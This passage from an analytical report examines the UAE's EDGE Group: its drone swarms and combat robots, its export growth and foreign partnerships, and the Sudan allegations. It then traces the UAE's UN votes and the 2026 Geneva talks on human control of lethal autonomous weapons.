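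The ground robots carry heavier weapons than the Hunters. The 20 tracked vehicles, which are probably Milrem's Type-X, will have 30 mm cannons, and the combat versions of the THeMIS will have 30 mm guns and indirect-fire weapons. The contract is for an experiment, although EDGE called it the world's largest combat robotics programme. Milrem is to test how such vehicles could fit into the UAE's forces, according to EDR Magazine's *EDGE Group to Supply World's Largest Combat UGV Order to the UAE* (2024). At IDEX 2025, Tawazun announced another purchase of tracked combat robots, for AED 288 million, without naming the supplier. It may be a follow-up order or a later stage of the Milrem contract.

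Helicopter orders may also be double counted. EDGE announced orders for 200 in January 2024 and 168 in January 2026, and it is unclear whether the second order is additional or turned part of the first into firm contracts. EDGE unveiled the HT-750 in February 2025, a year after the UAE first ordered it. EDGE does not sell the HT-750 or the HT-100 as a weapon. Al Jundi's *EDGE Secures Globally Significant Order to Supply 168 Advanced Unmanned Helicopters* (2026) repeats EDGE's own description of the HT-100 as an intelligence aircraft and the HT-750 as a logistics aircraft.

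### Sales abroad

EDGE has moved quickly from supplying one customer to exporting. Quwa put exports at about 2 per cent of sales when the group began and 35 per cent in 2024. At the Dubai Airshow in November 2025, Al Marar gave the share as "over 53 per cent" of revenue, according to Calibre Defence's *Dubai Airshow*. Iskandarani then reported that exports made up 70 per cent of the $5 billion in sales for all of 2025.

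The last two figures are hard to reconcile. If 53 per cent described the year up to the airshow, EDGE would have had to make more than a third of its annual sales in the last six weeks of 2025, all of them abroad, to finish at 70 per cent. More likely, the two figures measure different things. They may, for example, cover different periods or treat the foreign companies that EDGE owns differently. Exports have clearly grown, but the size of the increase is uncertain because EDGE has not explained its definitions.

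EDGE's largest deal abroad is a cooperation agreement to modernise Indonesia's armed forces, signed with the Indonesian company Republikorp in November 2025. Its estimated value of $7 billion exceeds everything EDGE sold in 2025. According to Al Defaiya's *EDGE Group Ends Dubai Airshow with Commitments Valued at Over US$7 Billion* (2025), the agreement "will result in" a separate purchase contract with the armed forces. Al Marar expected the last deliveries in eight years.

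The package is mostly conventional. Breaking Defense's *EDGE Group's $7B deal with Indonesia marks largest int'l foray yet* lists infantry fighting vehicles, ammunition, cyber-defence software, the SkyKnight air-defence missile and unmanned boats, all with some production in Indonesia. Only the boats are clearly autonomous in any sense, and their autonomy may be limited to steering. SkyKnight was not yet in service with the UAE when EDGE promised it to Indonesia.

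A smaller deal with Serbia matters more for the spread of attack drones. Al Marar confirmed to Barton in January 2026 that Serbia had agreed to buy Shadow 25 and Shadow 50 loitering munitions and another drone, the SM-2. He gave no numbers but called Serbia the Shadow's first export customer. Al Marar also told Breaking Defense that EDGE was in talks with Egypt and Morocco and active in sub-Saharan Africa.

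### Partners and EDGE Europe

EDGE supplies bombs for the TB2, a drone made by its Turkish partner Baykar. Gosselin-Malo (2024) reported in *UAE, Turkey collaborate on bombs for drones* that in January 2024 EDGE announced the "successful integration" of its Desert Sting 16 on the TB2 and released a video of a test drop off the Turkish coast. Two years later Al Marar told Barton that the integration was "complete". EDGE was probably announcing a successful test in 2024, while Al Marar probably meant that the weapon was ready for customers. By spring 2026 EDGE was also fitting its weapons to Baykar's larger Akinci.

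The arrangement gives EDGE access to every air force that flies the TB2, a much bigger market than Reach-S ever had. It also means EDGE supplies weapons for the aircraft that Reach-S was meant to undercut. The Desert Sting is a guided bomb, and the partnership has no obvious connection to autonomous targeting.

The joint venture with Anduril involves autonomy. Its first product, the Omen, runs on Lattice, Anduril's AI software, according to NextGen Defense (2025). Human control therefore depends more on this American software than on the airframe. Al Marar described the venture partly as an export base for Anduril, whose US factories have large domestic orders to fill.

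Europe is EDGE's newest market. On 11 June 2026 the group launched EDGE Europe, a company registered in France, with a head office in Paris and a site in Bordeaux for designing and building platforms (Breaking Defense's *UAE's EDGE Group launches European arm out of Paris*, 2026). EDGE also signed a cooperation framework with the DGA, France's arms procurement directorate. Zawya's *EDGE and DGA ink cooperation framework as EDGE Europe opens its headquarters* (2026) presents this as a first step towards meeting French regulatory and procurement standards. The framework allows EDGE to compete for orders but does not include one. Days later EDGE agreed to develop precision-guided weapons with the French manufacturer Safran (Essaid's *Edge and Safran sign pact to develop next-generation smart weapons*, 2026).

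The analyst Albert Vidal told Iskandarani that EDGE plans to sell what it makes in Europe as "locally made" and to use the networks of the firms it has bought. He thought EDGE would struggle to become one of the world's ten largest arms companies without selling to Western or NATO countries. Army Recognition (2026) put EDGE's new orders for 2025 at $7.96 billion and its backlog at $20.4 billion, about four years of sales at the 2025 rate.

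### The 2026 war

Iran's attacks on the UAE gave EDGE the combat record it had largely lacked. Khaled Al Zaabi, president of its Platforms & Systems cluster, told Iskandarani that only "a handful of products" had been battle proven before the war and that "a lot" were afterwards. He called this "the absolute selling point" and reported "magnitudes more" demand, but declined to give figures.

The evidence for the claim is much narrower. Al Marar named only two EDGE products among the systems used against the nearly 3,000 missiles and drones, the jammers SKYSHIELD and NAVCONTROL. Local systems were credited with 80 to 85 per cent of drone interceptions, but EDGE's share may be smaller, because Al Marar told Breaking Defense that those systems were "not necessarily EDGE". He also confirmed that SkyKnight had not been in service.

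Vidal told Iskandarani that EDGE's air-defence products were still in development when the war began. In Istanbul, Al Marar said he expected SkyKnight to be in service "very soon", but by August its release was scheduled for 2028. Halcon hoped to bring that date forward by building the system in phases.

"Battle proven" is therefore a fair description of the jammers, if the company's account of their use is right. The public evidence does not yet support applying it to the Hunter, Reach-S or EDGE's ground robots. A jammer's success in breaking the link between an Iranian drone and its satellites is not evidence that a swarm can tell a tank from a bus.

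The war did test EDGE's factories. In *Edge Group, the defence conglomerate driving the UAE's fast-growing arms industry*, Rashid (2026) describes a visit to the main site near Abu Dhabi, where there were bomb shelters between the buildings, production ran in three shifts and engineers from civilian work were making bomb casings. Some employees had reportedly slept on the factory floor. Buyers worried about wartime supply may care about this as much as the performance of any one weapon. EDGE is also building a 5,600-square-metre plant for small jet engines to power unmanned vehicles.

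EDGE has since deployed newer equipment, including the VORTEX-E interceptor and a naval version of SKYSHIELD, at the UAE Navy's demonstration with the US Navy in October 2026, according to Naval Today.

### Sudan and export controls

The most serious accusation about EDGE's products concerns Sudan, where paramilitaries have been fighting the army since April 2023. Iskandarani reported that, according to Amnesty International, the paramilitaries had used EDGE armoured vehicles equipped with French weapons. EDGE denies selling weapons used in Sudan. UN experts and many others have reported that the UAE backs the paramilitaries, which the UAE denies.

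Those are separate allegations. Amnesty's concerns vehicles that EDGE made, whoever delivered them. The allegation against the UAE is that its government supported one side, which could include supplying arms from any country and would not by itself implicate EDGE. Finding a vehicle on a battlefield also does not establish who sold it there. EDGE could have sold it lawfully to a customer that passed it on, in which case both Amnesty's finding and a narrow reading of the company's denial would be true. Amnesty's allegation, as Iskandarani describes it, does not include loitering munitions or armed drones.

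Export controls are meant to stop weapons from being passed on in this way. The UAE signed the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 but had not ratified it by 2025. States that ratify the treaty must assess the risk that a buyer will divert arms or use them in serious violations of the laws of war. They must refuse the sale if the risk of such violations is overriding.

EDGE's expansion will bring some of its exports under other governments' rules. Weapons shipped from Bordeaux will need a French licence, but a licence mainly governs the first sale. Amnesty says French equipment reached Sudan on Emirati vehicles. If so, France was depending on its customer to keep the equipment out of Sudan.

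## What EDGE and the UAE government say about human control

EDGE states on its product page for the Hunter 2-S that a pilot approves the attack, but that description covers only one weapon. EDGE executives' comments on AI and ethics and the UAE government's votes on autonomous weapons at the United Nations have been much less specific.

### EDGE on AI and ethics

In January 2024, Ahmed Al Khoori, then EDGE's strategy chief, told Combs that people used to think of an autonomous system as a weapon someone operates remotely. He said users would now get a system "that can operate autonomously, that can decide for the end user". In the same interview, he said EDGE had to work hard on its algorithms to reduce collateral damage dramatically, and that its systems must carry out their missions ethically.

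Al Khoori did not say whether the system would choose targets or would decide only the route or the number of drones to send, as in Halcon's 2022 account of the Hunter swarm. He was also describing a range that includes unarmed drones. His remark is therefore weak evidence that EDGE plans weapons that choose whom to attack, though an executive working under a firm rule requiring human approval would probably have worded it differently.

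Promising less collateral damage is also different from promising human control. A weapon could kill fewer bystanders than one aimed by a soldier while picking every target itself, and a person could approve every strike by an inaccurate weapon.

Al Khoori gave Al Jundi another interview, *Exporting unmanned technologies to the world*, after that month's UMEX fair. Asked about the benefits and challenges of AI, he mentioned only benefits, namely more power for the user and much less danger to human life. He also said that EDGE tailors its products to each customer's operational needs. If approval is a step in the software, customers may differ on whether they want it, and he did not say whether EDGE would remove it on request.

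EDGE's chairman, Faisal Al Bannai, spoke to an audience in Abu Dhabi that November about the ethics of military AI. According to *Experts discuss ethics of new tech in defence strategy* (Al Khawaldeh, 2024), he thought it natural for a country to defend its people with the best technology available, but said people often used technology for the wrong purposes. He said EDGE's inventions had many applications and that how to use them was a choice, citing a company that plants date palms with autonomous technology first developed for defence. He also listed a lack of legacy policy among the UAE's advantages in emerging technology.

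Trae Stephens, a co-founder of Anduril, shared the stage and argued that AI would reduce casualties by making weapons more accurate. That is a good reason to give soldiers better software, but it justifies removing the soldier only if the software is also better at judging whether a target is lawful, because a drone can accurately hit a vehicle it should not have targeted.

In these appearances, neither executive promised that a person would approve every lethal attack by an EDGE weapon. The closest thing to such a promise is the phrase "man in the loop" in the company's descriptions of the Hunter 2-S.

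### Three votes in New York

In December 2023, the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on LAWS, which Austria had proposed. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) lists the UAE among 11 states that abstained. A year later the UAE voted yes, according to the roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). It voted yes again in December 2025, when the United States no longer did, according to the tally in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

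| Date | For, against, abstaining | UAE | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2023 | 152, 4, 11 | Abstained | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
| 2 December 2024 | 166, 3, 15 | For | Informal consultations in New York in 2025 |
| 1 December 2025 | 164, 6, 7 | For | Continued work in the Geneva expert group |

A yes vote did not commit the UAE to a ban. Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, and in these three the Assembly asked for a report, meetings and more talks. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, called the third resolution a modest approach and was extremely disappointed that it lacked a call for states to start negotiating one. The United States, for example, voted for the 2024 resolution without supporting a treaty. A Reuters report carried by ThePrint in March 2026 lists the United States and Russia among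 the opponents of new binding rules.

Still, only three of the 11 states that abstained in 2023 voted yes in 2024: the UAE, Madagascar and Niger. China, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Türkiye abstained again, North Korea voted no and South Sudan did not vote. The UAE joined Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar in voting yes, which left Saudi Arabia as the only Gulf monarchy to abstain.

The UAE's reasons for changing its vote are a matter of conjecture. It abstained in 2023, when the United States voted yes, and voted yes in 2025, when the United States no longer did, so it was not simply following Washington.

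The UAE may have disliked putting the subject to a vote at all. In a speech to the Assembly's disarmament committee, apparently in autumn 2023, the UAE Mission to the UN stressed the importance of consensus on disarmament. The Geneva talks work by consensus, unlike the Assembly. A dislike of voting would explain the UAE's yes vote in 2025, when the resolution backed the Geneva group, better than its yes vote in 2024, when the resolution added meetings in New York.

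Reputation is another possible reason for the yes vote. EDGE was looking for Western partners, and the vote did it no harm. By the first vote, EDGE was already advertising the Hunter 2-S as having a man in the loop, so supporting talks on human control would not have contradicted its sales material.

### The UAE's position on a treaty

The UAE has been a party to the CCW since 2009, so it can take part in the GGE as a full member and block the group's decisions, which require consensus.

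The UAE has said little publicly about autonomous weapons. The 2023 speech covered nuclear weapons, Iran, North Korea and cyber-attacks, but not autonomous weapons. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the UN Secretary-General's report requested by the first resolution, reproduces replies from Egypt, Israel and the State of Palestine but none from the UAE or the Arab Group. It includes only replies received by 25 May 2024, and the UN was to post later ones online. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by the monitoring group Automated Decision Research, names the countries that spoke most often at the GGE's March 2026 session, and no Arab state is among them.

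In the 2023 speech, the UAE associated itself with the statements of the Arab Group and the Non-Aligned Movement. The movement has called for a binding instrument on LAWS for years. But India, also a member, voted against the 2023 resolution, so membership is poor evidence of what any one government would sign.

In October 2026, Omar Al Olama, the UAE minister responsible for AI, argued that the major powers must agree on how to regulate AI in destructive systems (Christou, 2026, *'Minimise catastrophes'*). This puts the UAE in favour of some regulation, but places the main responsibility on larger countries. A government could hold that view whether it wanted a binding treaty or a voluntary code.

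### Human control in the Geneva draft

From 2024 to 2026 the GGE worked on what its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called a rolling text. The group's mandate was to draft "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so the result might be a treaty or something weaker.

The draft that states discussed in March 2026 called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". Judgment here means that a person assesses whether an attack is lawful, and control means that people can limit or stop what the weapon does. "Context appropriate" means the amount can vary, so a swarm searching for tanks in an empty desert might need less supervision than one searching a town. This flexibility allows the phrase to cover very different weapons, but it also lets each military decide how much control is enough.

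Paragraph 36 made the idea more concrete. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, lists four components:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess whether an attack complies with the law
- limits on the type of target, the area, the time, the scale and the number of engagements
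- assurance that only a human can change the target or the mission parameters
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

Other paragraphs dealt with weapons whose effects are hard to foresee. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, supported a ban on using LAWS where a force cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. It also supported requiring the systems to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

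All this applies only to LAWS, which the GGE's *Rolling text* (2025) describes as combinations of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention.

### Applying the draft to a swarm

The Hunter 2-S is hard to classify because a pilot may choose the target while software decides which drones attack it. According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch explained how the group understood the definition shortly before it adopted its report in September 2026. A "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a category and the weapon works out which objects belong to it, the weapon is still a LAWS.

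The table applies his explanation to three hypothetical orders from a pilot to a swarm. The classification is also hypothetical.

| Order | What the software chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack these four vehicles | Which drones go to which vehicle | Probably outside the definition |
| Attack this convoy | How to divide the drones among all its vehicles | Probably outside, since the pilot identified the formation |
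| Attack any armoured vehicle on this road | The vehicles as well as the drones | LAWS |

The second order is the troubling one because it could send drones at a bus in the convoy. The draft's rules on human control might not apply to it, since it names a specific group. But the ordinary laws of war would still apply, and under them neither the pilot nor her commander may treat a convoy as one target when it contains civilians they could spare.

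In den Bosch also said that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. By that standard, a Hunter 2-S with software that could carry out the third order might be a LAWS even if its owner only ever gave the first. It is unclear whether the drones could classify a target and then attack it without waiting for the pilot, and the answer may differ between customers.

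If the swarm does count, a commander could limit it under paragraph 36 to tanks on one stretch of road, for 20 minutes, with no more than 14 drones. The software could then assign those drones in any way within those limits. If two missed, it could send two more at the same tank, provided the total stayed within 14. It could not target a fuel truck, because only a human may change the type of target.

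Deactivation is harder because a commander cannot stop a drone that has lost its radio link. A time limit built into the drone would still work.

The ICRC's concern about foreseeable effects applies to the number of drones, because the software might set that number only after the pilot has approved the strike. A commander could solve this by setting a maximum number of drones for each target.

Several states told the Secretary-General in 2024 that nominal human input, which has no real effect on the selection of targets, was not enough. A pilot who accepts every label the software proposes would be giving only nominal input, even if she followed EDGE's procedure faithfully.

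### How the 2026 talks ended

The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 states had agreed to it. That is the convention's entire membership, so it includes the UAE, but agreeing by consensus means only that no state blocked the report.

Three days before the agreement, Human Rights Watch had recommended that the draft attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Türkiye's delegate, speaking just before adoption, referred to the phrase as "control and human judgment", which leaves open, at least grammatically, whether a person must do the controlling. She put on record that the phrase should not be read as requiring constant direct human control, and that weapons could still perform autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised. On Türkiye's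 reading, a pilot could approve an attack once and leave a swarm to assign its drones until none were left.

At a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed, but it still considered the report a solid basis for negotiations. Russia welcomed the report but saw no need for new restrictions, and wanted each state to decide what form human control should take. It also argued that LAWS could reduce harm in war, much as Stephens had in Abu Dhabi.

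Automated Decision Research counted 76 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, 70 of them parties to the convention. It also counted 130 states that had at some point supported a binding instrument.

The parties met again in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on a set of rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened during the last night. The planned protocol became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. the text still provided for states to "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty,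 and he blames the United States as well as Russia.

The Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states agreed to develop a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but conceded that it might fall short. The major powers did not reach the agreement that Al Olama had asked for five weeks earlier.

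The General Assembly has continued to vote on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives a total that differs from those of the three earlier Assembly votes and appears to come from the disarmament committee's vote in autumn 2026. The total alone does not show whether the UAE was among the 163.

The Geneva decision means that new treaty rules on autonomy are unlikely before 2028, and EDGE's VORTEX-E interceptor could be in service by then. Until states agree on stronger rules, the UAE's forces and EDGE's foreign customers will decide how much human control to require, within the existing laws of war.
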